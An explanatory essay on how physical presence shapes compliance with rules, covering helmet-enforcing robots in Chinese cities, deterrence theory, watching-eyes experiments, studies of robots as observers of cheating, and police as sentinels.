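# Physical presence in enforcement: patrols, cameras, robots and AI agents that oversee people

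## The parts of enforcement and who can supply them

Enforcement means making people follow a rule. An enforcement agent is a person or machine that does this, such as a police officer, a ticket inspector or a roadside camera that fines drivers. Robots at Chinese junctions now remind cyclists to wear helmets, and some employers use software to assign work, track it and give lower ratings to staff who fall behind. The newest of these machines are AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions toward a goal, with or without a robot body. Criminologists and psychologists have studied for decades how much obedience depends on physical presence. An enforcer is physically present when it is in the same place as the people it oversees, visible to them and able to act there.

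An e-bike rider without a helmet reaches a junction in a Chinese city. Beijing has required helmets on e-bikes since 1 May 2026, and riders without one face a warning or a fine starting at 10 yuan (about $1.40), according to China Daily's *Beijing municipal legislature approves stricter electric bicycle safety regulations* (2025). In this example, the city tries four enforcers at the junction, for a month each.

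A painted sign can remind e-bike riders to wear helmets, but nothing happens to those who ignore it. A camera on a pole records every passing rider, but nothing happens to those without helmets unless someone later reviews the footage. An officer at the kerb can stop a rider and ask where the helmet is. Riders in Shanghai told police that their helmets had broken or that the day was too hot, according to Shine's *Police begin to fine e-bikers not wearing helmets*. An officer can weigh such an excuse, keep the rider at the roadside, or impose the fine, which is 30 yuan in Shanghai. A wheeled robot in a police cap, like those now at work in Hangzhou, can pick out a rider without a helmet and speak to them, but it can't hold a rider who keeps going.

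### Five things an enforcer may do

The four months differ in which of five things somebody, or something, did about the bare head:

- **Notice** the breach while it happens or afterwards.
- **Identify** the person, well enough to find him again.
- **Speak** to him, whether to remind, warn, order or listen.
- **Stop** the act, by blocking the way or holding the bike.
- **Penalise** it, with a fine or some other cost.

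Each part can occur without the others. Hangzhou government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a robot telling a rider, "The gentleman in black, your vehicle has gone past the stop line." The robot detected the breach and addressed the right man without identifying him. A speed camera identifies the car's owner from the number plate but doesn't speak to the driver.

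Lawyers who write about automation usually divide the process differently. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) splits it into surveillance, which detects a possible offence; analysis, which identifies the suspect and settles guilt; and action, which carries out the penalty. Its example is the red-light camera. A sensor triggers the camera when a car enters the junction on red, though many systems overlook the first tenth or two of a second. The camera photographs the car entering and then in the middle of the junction, and logs the date, time and speed. A computer looks up the plate, finds the registered owner's address, and prints and mails the ticket, perhaps after a cursory look by an official. This division suits tickets well, because a ticket deals with an offence only after it has happened. Speaking and stopping need to be separate parts because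 they can change what the rider does while the breach is still going on.

In the narrow sense, automated enforcement means that a machine both detects the breach and issues the penalty, as red-light and speed cameras do. Hartzog and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any computer system that uses unattended sensors to determine that someone has committed a crime or is about to, and then responds, even if only by warning the person or informing the police. A helmet robot counts as automated enforcement only in the broad sense.

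The table sets seven enforcers against the five parts.

| Enforcer | Notice | Identify | Speak | Stop | Penalise | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of eyes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Recording camera | Only if someone views the footage | Sometimes, later | No | No | No | No |
| Speed camera | Yes, speeding | The vehicle, by its plate | No | No | Yes, by post | Usually not |
| Police officer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
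| Patrolling robot without powers | Yes, certain breaches | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Robot that reports to police | Yes, certain breaches | Passes on a record | Yes | No | No, an officer decides | Yes |
| Software supervisor | Yes, work done through the system | Yes, by login | By message | Sometimes, by locking an account | Sometimes, if the employer allows it | No body; goes where the worker's device goes |

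Robots of the kind in the fifth row patrol a street near a museum in Shanghai, detect riders without helmets and give them spoken reminders (Shanghai government, *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai*, 2026). The Hangzhou model in the sixth row also sends a file to the traffic police when a rider ignores three reminders. A human officer then decides what to do with the file (Popa, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, 2026). Riders who ignore the Hangzhou robot may therefore face police action, though the two robots might look much the same to them.

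Only the officer has a plain "yes" in every column. But an officer can look in only one direction at a time and works a limited shift, which is one reason cities want machines. Movement has its own column because riders soon learn where a fixed device stands, while a patrol can turn up somewhere else. The range of movement varies. An officer can follow a rider down a side street, whereas the Hangzhou robots roll between preset positions at their junctions, according to CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026).

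### What a comparison of presence with monitoring compares

Passive monitoring means watching or recording with no one on the spot who can respond. The camera on the pole is a simple example. Comparing helmet use under the camera and under the officer doesn't isolate the effect of presence, because the two differ in nearly every column of the table, and any of those differences, or some mixture of them, could explain the result. An enforcer may have or lack each of five parts, which makes 32 possible enforcers, or 64 if movement counts too, and an experiment with two arms compares only two of them.

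An experiment is more informative when researchers know which parts of enforcement it changed. They could learn what the voice adds by putting the same robot at the junction with its speaker on for some weeks and off for others. Playing the same words from a loudspeaker on a pole would help show what the body adds. Putting a notice on the robot's chest that it reports to the police would test the threat of a penalty without changing the voice or the body.

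A single device can work in several ways. *Understanding Car Parks, Crime and CCTV* (Tilley, 1993), a report for the British Home Office on closed-circuit television, lists nine ways in which cameras might reduce car crime. Some act on the offender, as when the camera helps the police catch him or he stays away because he fears being recorded. Others rely on staff, whom an operator can send to a suspicious scene. Several work through drivers. Those who see the cameras may feel safer and use the car park more, which puts more people there to witness a theft, and the signs may remind drivers to lock their cars.

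These mechanisms have different requirements. Someone must be watching the monitors to send a guard, and the pictures must be clear enough to use in court. The mechanisms would also produce different patterns, which an evaluator could use to tell them apart. Tilley's example is cars parked in the camera's blind spots. These cars should remain vulnerable if thieves fear evidence on tape, but they should be safer too if the signs have persuaded drivers to lock up.

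Tilley's description of Hartlepool, a town in northern England, also shows that it can be unclear where passive monitoring ends. Operators there staffed a control room day and night, and could send security officers or call the police station on a direct line. American police departments have similar but larger operations in their Real-Time Crime Centers, which bring camera feeds, number-plate readers and gunshot detectors into one command room, according to *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a law-review article. A camera with an operator and a guard behind it can supply speech and a physical stop within minutes, but a thief cannot tell it from one that feeds an unwatched recorder.

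People respond to the powers they believe an enforcer has, as well as those it actually has. A rider may obey a robot because he thinks it can fine him, even if it can't. Tilley expected such effects to be short-lived because, when the risk only appears to have risen, many offenders may learn that they can safely carry on. A two-week experiment could end before the effect fades.

### Deterrence and its three elements

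A person is deterred when they refrain from an act because they expect a bad outcome from it, so deterrence is only part of what an enforcer does. An officer who takes hold of a rider's handlebars prevents the ride without deterring anyone, and a robot that reminds a forgetful rider of the helmet in his basket may change his behaviour without frightening him. Criminologists often reserve "general deterrence" for the effect of the threat on everybody and "specific deterrence" for the effect of punishment on the person punished.

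Deterrence theory goes back to the Enlightenment writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. It has three elements: certainty, the probability that punishment follows the act; severity, how much the punishment hurts; and speed, how soon it comes. In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, Beccaria held that certainty prevents more crime than severity does. He argued that a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a heavier one that people hope to escape. He also wanted punishment to come soon after the crime, because a short interval leads people to associate the two and see the crime as the cause of the punishment.

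Bentham treated the same elements more arithmetically. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* he required the value of the punishment to outweigh the profit of the offence, and observed that the profit is usually more certain and more immediate than the punishment. The rider without a helmet enjoys the breeze now and may never be fined. Bentham therefore held that the less certain or more distant a punishment is, the heavier it must be.

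The economist Gary Becker later gave the calculation its modern form, which Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, set out. Let *p* be the probability of punishment. A person commits the offence if

*p* × U(offend, punished) + (1 − *p*) × U(offend, unpunished) > U(not offend),

where U is the value that the person places on each outcome. Suppose that riding bareheaded is worth 2 yuan of comfort to a rider and the fine is 30 yuan, and that nothing else matters to him. He leaves the helmet at home whenever 2 is greater than 30*p*, that is, whenever the chance of a fine is below 1 in 15. A fine of 300 yuan would move that threshold to 1 in 150.

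A fine of 30 yuan with a 1 in 10 chance and a fine of 300 yuan with a 1 in 100 chance both cost the rider 3 yuan on average. In Becker's model, a person who dislikes risk fears the rare heavy penalty more, and the state also saves on policing, so Becker favoured low probabilities and long sentences. Beccaria would choose the frequent small fine, because he thought the hope of escaping a distant punishment removes the fear of it. The disagreement is over whether people multiply a penalty by its probability or treat a small chance as zero. This matters for machines because a camera or a robot is a cheap way to respond to many small breaches but does not by itself make the penalty heavier.

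The certainty of punishment is the chance of apprehension multiplied by the chances of prosecution after apprehension, conviction after prosecution, and a sanction after conviction (Nagin, *Deterrence*). If police catch 1 offender in 10 and each later stage succeeds nine times in ten, about 7 offenders in 100 are punished. If the later stages never failed, that would rise only to 10, while doubling the chance of capture would raise it to nearly 15.

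The links may also differ in how much they frighten people. Apprehension can bring the disapproval of family and friends or a loss of standing before any court has acted, and criminologists call the deterrent force of these consequences "fear of arrest". Bentham allowed for something similar when he counted legal punishment as one of four sanctions on conduct. A rebuke in front of a crowd at a junction might be a very mild form of the same thing. Nagin also has this risk of apprehension in mind when he distinguishes police who act as sentinels, preventing an act by standing where it would happen, from police who catch people afterwards.

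Researchers have studied speed much less, partly because it is hard to measure. Nagin adds that theory gives no clear prediction about its effect, because anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person facing some other punishment may reasonably want to get it over with. The enforcers in the table differ sharply in speed. A spoken warning arrives within seconds of the breach, while a ticket from a speed camera arrives by post.

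### How researchers test enforcement

Cities send officers to the places where people break rules. A junction with an officer may therefore have more people without helmets than a junction without one, even if the officer reduces the number. Durlauf and Nagin make the general point that crime and punishment influence each other, so a correlation between them cannot show which caused which.

A randomised trial assigns the treatment by chance. For example, a city could randomly choose 30 of 60 junctions to receive robots, then count helmets at all 60. Since the choice doesn't depend on traffic or riders' habits, the two groups should differ at the start only by luck, and a large difference afterwards is probably due to the robots.

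A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can detect an effect that each study was too small to establish, but it averages over the different combinations of measures those studies tested. For example, Campbell Collaboration's *Closed circuit television (CCTV) as a crime prevention tool* (2024) summarises a review of 44 evaluations, 34 of them from the United Kingdom, so its conclusions depend heavily on British cameras and how they are run.

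Displacement is the movement of offences to another place or time when one place is guarded, as when riders without helmets take the next street to avoid the robot. Riders may instead start wearing helmets at nearby junctions that have no robot, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Either effect can mislead a researcher who uses the next street as the comparison, because displacement makes the robot look more effective than it is and diffusion makes it look less effective.

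### Compliance and its motives

Compliance means doing what a rule or an instruction requires, whatever the motive. A researcher counting helmets at a junction would record three riders as compliant even if one fears the fine, another agrees with the rule and would wear a helmet without it, and the third wears one out of habit.

The Hangzhou rider whom the robot called "the gentleman in black" moved back behind the line at once, but here too the reason is unclear. He may have feared a penalty, seen that he was in the way, or felt foolish with everyone looking at him.

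The motives should have different effects once the enforcer leaves or circumstances change. Fear ought to fade when the rider sees that the officer has gone, unless she suspects that he will be back. Agreement doesn't depend on the officer's presence, though it can turn into resentment if the enforcement seems unfair. Habit also lasts without an officer, but it depends on routine, and a borrowed bike or a new route to work may be enough to break it. The maker of the Hangzhou robots is relying partly on habit. Cao Hui, who heads the company's unmanned-systems centre, told Reuters that the aim is to give a timely reminder before bad behaviour becomes habitual, rather than to punish the violation afterwards. Testing whether this works would require counting helmets again after the robot has left.

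## Being watched by pictures, people and robots

Some psychologists think that a picture of a pair of eyes makes people behave better because it gives them the sense that somebody is watching. They call this the watching-eyes effect. A picture can do none of the five things that an enforcer may do, so the effect, if it is real, shows what the sense of being observed can do by itself.

The usual explanation starts from reputation. People avoid known cheats and prefer to deal with those they have seen behave well, so they benefit from behaving well in front of others. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, argue that humans are so sensitive to being watched that even a picture of eyes can prompt good behavior. The brain has cells that respond selectively to faces and eyes, and these may react to a photocopy much as they would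 to a person. Later psychologists proposed that the eyes first catch a person's attention, which then turns to the self, and the person starts to care, without noticing it, how others would judge the act.

No step in this chain requires the person to believe that the picture can see. Someone who responds to a poster in this way isn't estimating a risk, unlike a rider who weighs a fine against his comfort, as in Becker's model. Researchers therefore can't test the mechanism simply by asking people whether they felt watched.

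### Coffee money and stolen bicycles

The best-known test took place in a coffee room at Newcastle University in England. The 48 members of the psychology division paid for their drinks through an honesty box, and the room's layout made it unlikely that anyone would see who hadn't paid. A notice at eye height listed the prices. For ten weeks, Bateson and her colleagues put a new picture on the notice each week, alternating between a pair of eyes and flowers. Every week they counted the money and measured the milk used as a rough guide to the number of drinks.

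The box took in 41.7 pence per litre of milk in the weeks with eyes and 15.1 pence in the weeks with flowers, a 2.76-fold difference. Takings rose at every change from flowers to eyes and fell at every change back. A litre of milk goes into many cups, though, so even in the weeks with eyes most drinkers must have paid little or nothing.

Carbon and Hesslinger (2011), in *Bateson et al.'s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, criticised the study's design and statistics. The weeks with eyes and the weeks with flowers alternated in a fixed order instead of a random one, so anything else with a fortnightly rhythm could have produced the same pattern. The researchers had only weekly totals, so nobody knows whether many people paid a little more or a few paid a lot. Takings also varied much more in the weeks with eyes, and when Carbon and Hesslinger corrected for this, the *p*-value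 rose from .011 to .054. (A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the pictures had no effect, and researchers usually want it below .05.) But a simpler test that only ranks the weeks still gave .016. There are 25 ways to pair one of the five weeks with eyes with one of the five weeks with flowers, and the eyes brought in more in 24 of them.

The eyes may also have worked in some way other than suggesting an observer. Carbon and Hesslinger asked 13 people to rate the original pictures. The more a picture seemed to observe them, the more money had gone into the box the week it was displayed, but how frightening the picture looked was linked to the money almost exactly as strongly. Eyes might also simply draw attention to a notice about paying. Bateson and colleagues thought this unlikely, since everyone already knew the rule and nobody making a drink could miss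 the notice. *Images of Eyes Enhance Investments in a Real-Life Public Good*, a field experiment on litter, supports them. People spent about twice as long clearing up rubbish when they saw eyes instead of flowers, even though more of them noticed the request to clear up when it came with flowers.

Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012), in *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, tested the idea on bicycle theft. They put up large signs showing a man's eyes at three places on the Newcastle campus where bicycles were often stolen. Thefts at these places fell from 39 in the year before to 15 in the year after. Meanwhile, thefts on the rest of the campus rose from 31 to 51. The campus total hardly changed, going from 70 to 68 (the 68 includes two thefts with no recorded location).

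The most likely explanation is that the signs displaced thefts to places without them. Of the 51 thefts away from the signs, 21 were at places that had lost no bicycles the year before, many of them within a few hundred metres of a sign. The researchers suggest that thieves thought each sign applied to one spot and that they only had to move out of sight. The researchers also calculated that the effect was larger than that of any camera scheme in a review of 41, but they warned that displacement inflates this measure.

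Besides the eyes, the signs carried the headline "Cycle Thieves: We Are Watching You", the name "Operation Crackdown" and the logo of the local police. A thief might reasonably have inferred that the police had added patrols or cameras, in which case the signs worked as a threat of being caught. Thieves took 8 bicycles from the three places in the first six months and 7 in the second, so the bluff showed no sign of wearing off, although Tilley had predicted that the effect of car-park cameras would. People may still learn to ignore such signs. The university didn't know who the thieves were, and if new ones kept arriving, the sign was new to each of them. Nettle and colleagues suggest combining cheap signs with occasional real surveillance, so that people sometimes see evidence that the claim is true.

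### Generosity and misbehaviour

Most experiments on watching eyes have measured generosity, often with the Dictator Game, in which one person receives some money and decides alone how much of it, if any, to give to a stranger. In *The watching eyes effect in the Dictator Game* (Nettle, Harper and colleagues, 2013), 118 students each divided £5 in coins in private behind a curtain. Posters on the walls carried a request not to eat or drink, along with either a pair of eyes or the university's logo. With the eyes, 80% gave something, compared with 63% with the logo. But the average gift didn't rise, partly because fewer people gave away more than half (9% with the eyes, 22% with the logo). The eyes seemed to push people towards a modest, respectable gift. The students felt about equally anonymous under both posters, which fits an unconscious mechanism but doesn't confirm one.

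Stefanie Northover and three colleagues ran two meta-analyses and found no significant effect of images of eyes on generosity. One pooled 26 experiments with 2,732 people that measured how much people gave, and the other pooled 27 experiments with 19,512 people that measured whether they gave anything at all. The effect sizes were .03 and .13, according to *Two meta-analyses find no evidence that “Big Brother” eyes boost generosity* (Fradera, 2016); psychologists usually call an effect of .2 small. *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images* (Raihani and Bshary, 2012) reports a large online experiment in which people gave more when they saw flowers than when they saw eyes.

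Northover gave another reason for doubt in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Many of the positive results held only under certain conditions, which differed from study to study. In one experiment the eyes affected men but not women, and in another they affected people who weren't angry. Some researchers found an effect only when few people were around, and others only when many were. Each of these conditions might be real, but researchers who divide their data in enough ways will usually find some group in which the eyes seem to work. Few of these conditional findings have held up in a second experiment.

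Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) looked at misbehaviour instead and got a much more favourable result. In *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, they pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants on littering, lying, bribery, bicycle theft and similar acts, and reported that pictures of eyes reduced the risk of antisocial behaviour by 35%.

The 35% reduction comes from an odds ratio of .65, so it is a reduction in odds, not in risk. Suppose 40 people in 100 drop litter when there are no pictures of eyes. The odds of littering are then 40 to 60, or .67. Multiplying by .65 gives odds of .43, which means that about 30 people in 100 litter when there are pictures of eyes. The risk has fallen by about a quarter, not by 35%. The two measures are close only when the misbehaviour is rare.

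The estimate also depends on how the experiments are combined. A fixed-effect model assumes that every experiment measures the same underlying effect, so the largest experiments dominate. A random-effects model allows the effect to differ between settings and gives small experiments more weight. Across all 15 experiments, the estimated reduction in odds was 35% with the random-effects model and 12% with the fixed-effect model. Dear and colleagues preferred the random-effects model because the results varied more than chance would explain. Its plausible range for the reduction was about 10% to 53%.

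Much of the gap between 35% and 12% comes from one very large experiment on dog fouling, in which the charity Keep Britain Tidy put up posters of eyes at 240 sites. Dear and colleagues compared these sites with the areas next to them and recorded a slightly harmful effect, but dog mess fell by 44% to 50% in both sets of places. The posters may have led owners to clean up along the whole walk, which would be a diffusion of benefits. The fall may also have had another cause, such as a change in the weather, in which case the posters had no effect.

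Dear and colleagues think that the results on generosity and on misbehaviour are compatible, because reputation works differently in the two cases. In experiments they cite, people judged a fictional man by what he had paid for a charity concert ticket. Participants thought him colder if he paid less than the suggested amount, but no warmer if he paid more. Being watched therefore gives people a good reason not to be caught cheating but little reason to be very generous. If pictures of eyes work through reputation, they should discourage littering more reliably than they encourage large gifts.

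This fits the Dictator Game experiment at Newcastle, where the eyes reduced the number of people who gave nothing without raising the average. But the setting might also explain the results, and might matter more than the kind of act, since most of the generosity experiments took place in laboratories or online, while many of those on misbehaviour took place in cafés, streets and car parks. The coffee room study shows how hard it is to separate setting from act, because someone who leaves 30 pence for a cup of tea may be giving generously or merely declining to steal. Dear and colleagues left that study out of their pool because they couldn't tell which it measured.

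In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), Daniel Nettle, one of the coffee-room researchers, argues that the setting matters. He was replying to two books that had cited the coffee-room study as a famous result that failed to replicate. He claims only that pictures of eyes can make people behave better when the task is real, people don't know they are in an experiment, few real people are watching, and few would do the right thing anyway. A typical laboratory study meets none of these conditions. Participants know that a researcher will look at their choices, so a picture adds little to the scrutiny they already feel, and most of them behave well from the start. Nettle knew of no attempt to repeat the coffee-room study itself.

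Nettle is right that a null result in a laboratory is weak evidence about how people behave at an honesty box. In their own experiment, Carbon and Hesslinger showed eyes or flowers to 138 students and found no difference, but they mostly measured how the students thought they would act in imagined situations, such as lending notes to a classmate, and no money was at stake.

Nettle's claim about real settings is weaker. He had seen several positive results there and no negative ones, but admitted he hadn't kept up with the research. Oda (2019) had already listed some negative results in *Is the Watching-Eye Effect a Fluke?* In three experiments, researchers left letters lying about to see whether people would post them, and found that images of eyes had no effect. Others placed images of eyes by collection boxes and found that they didn't increase donations, although they did in a similar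 experiment elsewhere. These experiments used real tasks and people who didn't know anyone was studying them, so they meet at least two of Nettle's conditions.

Oda still thinks the effect may be real but depends on circumstances. In three field experiments with collection boxes, one in a Japanese tavern, pictures of eyes worked better when fewer people were nearby. Real onlookers may make the pictures redundant, which is Nettle's third condition. Oda also cites an experiment and a meta-analysis in which the effect appeared only when people saw the eyes briefly. If people grow used to an image, a poster at a bus stop might influence visitors more than it influences people who pass it every morning.

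Wang, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, tested many such conditions at once. They collected 216 effects from 91 articles and found a small but significant effect overall. For acts that people either do or don't do, the odds ratio was about 1.26, which would raise the number of people behaving as desired from 50 in 100 to about 56. The size of the effect did not differ significantly by type of experiment, type of behaviour or how long people saw the eyes. This counts against Nettle's explanation and that of Dear and colleagues, though not decisively, since a broad category such as "field experiment" can combine studies that meet Nettle's conditions with studies that don't. The simplest reading is that eyes have a weak effect on average, and that nobody can yet predict where it will be stronger.

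### What a real observer adds

An experiment with a picture can only show what people do when they feel observed and nobody is there. In *Does observability affect prosociality?*, Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018) pooled 134 effects from 117 papers, with 788,164 participants. The studies covered every kind of observation, from images of eyes to audiences who learned both a participant's name and what he or she had given. People behaved more helpfully when observed, but the correlation was small, at .141. If half of all the people in an experiment help, a correlation of this size means that about 57 in 100 help when observed and about 43 in 100 when not.

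The effect of being watched was stronger when a real person was there only to observe the participants than when there was only a cue, such as a picture. It was also stronger when participants expected their choices to affect how others would treat them, and when they would meet the same people repeatedly. These findings fit the idea that participants cared about their reputations, because a reputation matters only if somebody can act on it.

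Bradley and colleagues found that real observers had larger effects in the laboratory than in the field. Nettle expects the reverse for pictures, but the two claims don't conflict. In a laboratory, a real observer may be the only thing a participant has to think about, while a person in the street has other things to attend to. A picture in a laboratory may add less, because the researcher is already watching the participant.

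The pooled figures are a poor guide to an officer's full effect, because riders also respond to his power to stop them. They are better evidence of the effect he would have if he could only watch.

### Robots that only watch

As a watcher, a robot that stands and looks around falls between a poster and a person. It is physically in the room and can turn its head towards someone, but people may doubt whether it understands what it sees or would care.

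*Robot Presence and Human Honesty* (Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments with such robots, the first of which tempted people to cheat at a simple task. Participants saw a square full of dots for 1.25 seconds and had to say whether the left or the right half held more. In one block of 42 rounds they earned 10 cents whenever they answered "right" and 1 cent whenever they answered "left", whether or not the answer was correct. In another block the rewards were reversed. The instructions still asked them to be as accurate as possible. Honest mistakes go in both directions, while cheating produces mostly profitable ones, so the researchers calculated a cheating index by subtracting the share of costly mistakes from the share of profitable ones.

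Sixty people in Pittsburgh did the task either alone, with a researcher in the room, or with a robot. The robot was a tablet that displayed two eyes, on a motorised neck clamped to a desk. Neither the robot nor the researcher could see the participant's screen. The researcher followed prompts on a tablet to glance at the participant on the same schedule as the robot.

The cheating index was .286 for people who were alone, .199 with the robot and .201 with the researcher. In a block of 42 rounds, people made about 12 more profitable mistakes than costly ones when alone, and about 8 more with either the robot or the researcher. On these averages, the robot reduced cheating about as much as the person did.

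With only 20 people in each group, however, the reduction is uncertain. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how accurately they answered. The difference in the index reached statistical significance, at *p* = .05, only after the researchers combined the robot and human groups and used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would have given about .10. Dear and colleagues entered the experiment in their meta-analysis as 7 cheats out of 20 with the robot and 9 out of 20 alone. The averages for the robot and the researcher were almost identical, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference between them.

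Participants rated their guilt lower with the robot (1.50 on a scale from 1 to 7) than with the researcher (2.42) or when alone (2.20). They thought the robot had looked at them 46% of the time and the researcher 27%, although both had followed the same schedule. The robot seemed to make people feel watched without making them feel judged. Hoffman and colleagues expected that if organisations use robots merely as a presence to discourage cheating, people will probably learn this from experience and ignore them.

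Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues (2016), in *Let's Be Honest*, then tested a robot outside the laboratory. They put a tray of sweet snacks on a table in a busy student common area, with a sign marking it as reserved, and counted how many people took some. In three sessions nobody guarded the table. In three others a person sat beside it, reading and avoiding eye contact, and in the last three a tall robot stood there, swaying slightly, blinking and looking around at random. Neither the person nor the robot spoke.

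Few people took anything, and the result depends on whom one counts.

| Observer | Took food, of those who looked at the table | Of those who passed within two metres | Of everyone who crossed the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 9 of 106 (8.5%) | 9 of 308 (2.9%) | 9 of 465 (1.9%) |
| Person | 2 of 95 (2.1%) | 2 of 210 (1.0%) | 2 of 439 (0.5%) |
| Robot | 15 of 219 (6.8%) | 15 of 303 (5.0%) | 15 of 617 (2.4%) |

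Forlizzi and colleagues calculated the rate of theft among people who looked at the table, and concluded that the robot was about as ineffective as an empty chair. But 72% of passers-by looked at the table when the robot was there, against 34% when nobody was guarding it, and the extra onlookers make the robot's theft rate look lower. Among all passers-by, people took food more often with the robot than with no one. That comparison isn't entirely fair either, because the person at the table seemed to keep people at a distance. The safest comparison uses everyone who crossed the area, since neither the robot nor the person is likely to have changed that number much. By that measure, theft was slightly more common with the robot than with nobody, and least common with the person.

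Even this ranking rests on very little data. Of the 15 people who took food in front of the robot, 13 did so in a single session. In the other two sessions, only 2 of 171 passers-by took anything, about the same rate as with the person. In the first two unguarded sessions, 6 of 94 did. Anyone who had stopped after two sessions of each kind would have concluded that the robot worked well. The 15 cases were also not independent, since 4 of the 15 people took a snack after watching someone else do it, and one student may have prompted several others. Forlizzi and colleagues reported no significance tests because so few people took anything.

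The remarks of passers-by are more informative than the totals. One student told a friend, "It's a robot, we could take a cookie." Another got a friend to turn the robot round so that he could take one unseen. People waved at the robot, photographed it and asked it for a cookie, but nobody spoke to the person at the table. Forlizzi and colleagues suggest that people judged the robot only by its ability to catch them, whereas the person could also disapprove. They add that some may have taken food just to see how the robot would react. The person could also have challenged them at any moment, or even been one of those for whom the food was reserved.

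The third experiment, in *Cheating with robots* (Petisca, Esteves and Paiva, 2019), compared two kinds of robot. Seventy-two people at a Portuguese university threw a virtual die 20 times. Before each throw they silently guessed whether the higher number would be on the top or the bottom face, and reported their guess only after seeing the result. Nobody could catch a lie, but blind guesses should be right about half the time, so a group that does much better must include some cheats. Participants won 5 euros if they scored 75 points. An honest player would average about 70, so a few lies were usually enough to win.

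Some participants played alone. Others had a robotic head next to them that silently followed their movements. A third group had the same kind of head opposite them, and it gave the instructions aloud, announced when ten throws were left and read out the score at the end. The average rate of correct guesses was .59 for those who played alone, .53 with the silent robot and .58 with the talking one.

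Petisca and colleagues compared each group's score with the .50 that honest guessing would give. People who were alone or with the talking robot scored significantly above .50, but those with the silent robot did not. The researchers therefore concluded that the silent robot inhibited cheating and the talking one did not.

The tests don't support that conclusion, because two groups that hardly differ can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. The relevant test compares all three groups directly, and Petisca and colleagues found no significant difference when they ran it (*p* = .355). The gap between the two robots is .05, or one throw in 20. One participant in the talking group claimed a correct guess on every throw, and without that person the group's average would fall to about .56. The researchers acknowledged that their groups were too small to show that one robot worked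 better than another.

The silent head also stood where it could see the participant's screen, and the talking head did not, so any real difference between them might come from position rather than speech. People felt about equally watched by the two robots, at 3.62 and 3.88 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.4 for those who were alone. Petisca and colleagues suggest that talking revealed the robot's limits, because once it had recited its script, people could tell that it couldn't catch them in a lie. With a silent robot, as with a security camera, people are left to wonder what it can do. This idea is plausible, but the experiment was too small to test it.

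None of the robots in the three experiments could hold a conversation. Hoffman's spoke a set sentence when the participant had finished, Forlizzi's was silent, and Petisca's followed a script. Someone who reaches for a reserved snack in front of another person may be asked about it. A robot that could ask "Are you with the meeting?" and respond sensibly to the answer would show that it had noticed, and the person would have to either stop or lie to it. If Petisca and colleagues are right that clumsy speech exposes a robot's limits, fluent speech might lead people to credit it with more understanding than it has. Researchers could test this by using silent, scripted and conversational versions of one robot at the same table, with enough sessions that one group of hungry students could not skew the result.

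## How an officer on the spot changes an offender's choice

Unlike the pictures and robots in the experiments on watching, a police officer can physically stop a thief, and the thief knows it. The thief risks being stopped during the theft and, even after getting away, being arrested later. These separate threats correspond to two different kinds of police work.

### Sentinels and apprehension agents

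Nagin, Solow and Lum, in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (2015), distinguish between police as "apprehension agents", who catch people after the act, and police as sentinels, whose presence makes the act look unlikely to succeed. They argue that most of the evidence that police prevent crime comes from the sentinel role.

An arrest can prevent only crimes later than the one that led to it, by taking the offender off the street or by frightening him and others who hear about it. Some studies suggest that people think arrest more likely once it has happened to them, but Nagin and colleagues found little other evidence that arrests in themselves deter much crime. A sentinel can prevent a crime that someone is about to commit. A would-be robber who sees an officer expects to fail, which would leave him without the money, and the police might catch him in the attempt.

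Wilson and McLaren argued in 1972 that a patrolman takes away a thief's chance of succeeding but not his wish to steal. Criminologists use the term "capable guardian" for anyone whose presence has this effect, including a neighbour or a shopkeeper. Police presence matters most in places with no other capable guardians.

An officer's roles as sentinel and as apprehender depend on each other. Thieves would soon learn to ignore officers who never arrested anyone. Mourtgos found in *The consequences of restricting police arrest authority* that limits on officers' power to arrest can weaken deterrence and increase crime, which suggests that a robot without powers may not work as a sentinel for long. Apprehension often depends on somebody having been there, because most solved crimes are solved by catching the offender at the scene or through an eyewitness. Faster responses to emergency calls don't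 seem to produce more arrests, probably because most people call long after the offender has gone.

### The offender's calculation

Nagin and colleagues describe the offender's choice with a formula. A person takes a criminal opportunity if

*G* − *p* × *s* × *S* − *C* > *K*.

*G* is the gain from the crime, including any thrill. *p* is the chance that the police catch the offender, *s* is the chance of a sanction if they do, and *S* is the harm that sanction does him, including the reaction of family and employers. *C* covers harms unrelated to sanctions, such as shame or a victim who fights back. *K* is the smallest net gain for which he would commit the crime, and it is higher for people who have better legal ways to earn money. In Becker's formula, *p* was the probability of punishment, which here is *p* × *s*.

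Suppose a thief sees a bicycle he could sell for £100. If the police caught him, he would have a 50% chance of a punishment he would pay £400 to avoid. He estimates his other costs at £10 and won't steal the bicycle for a profit under £20. So *G* = 100, *s* = 0.5, *S* = 400, *C* = 10 and *K* = 20.

On a quiet street where *p* is 0.1, the expected punishment costs him 0.1 × 0.5 × 400 = £20. His profit is 100 − 20 − 10 = £70, so he takes the bicycle. If an officer nearby raises *p* to 0.4, the expected punishment rises to £80 and the profit falls to £10, so he leaves it. The highest risk that he will tolerate is

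*p*\* = (*G* − *C* − *K*) / (*s* × *S*) = 70 / 200 = 0.35.

Suppose the courts double the punishment to £800 but the street stays quiet. The expected punishment is only £40 and the profit is still £50, so he takes the bicycle. At this level of risk, the punishment would have to rise to £1,400 to deter him.

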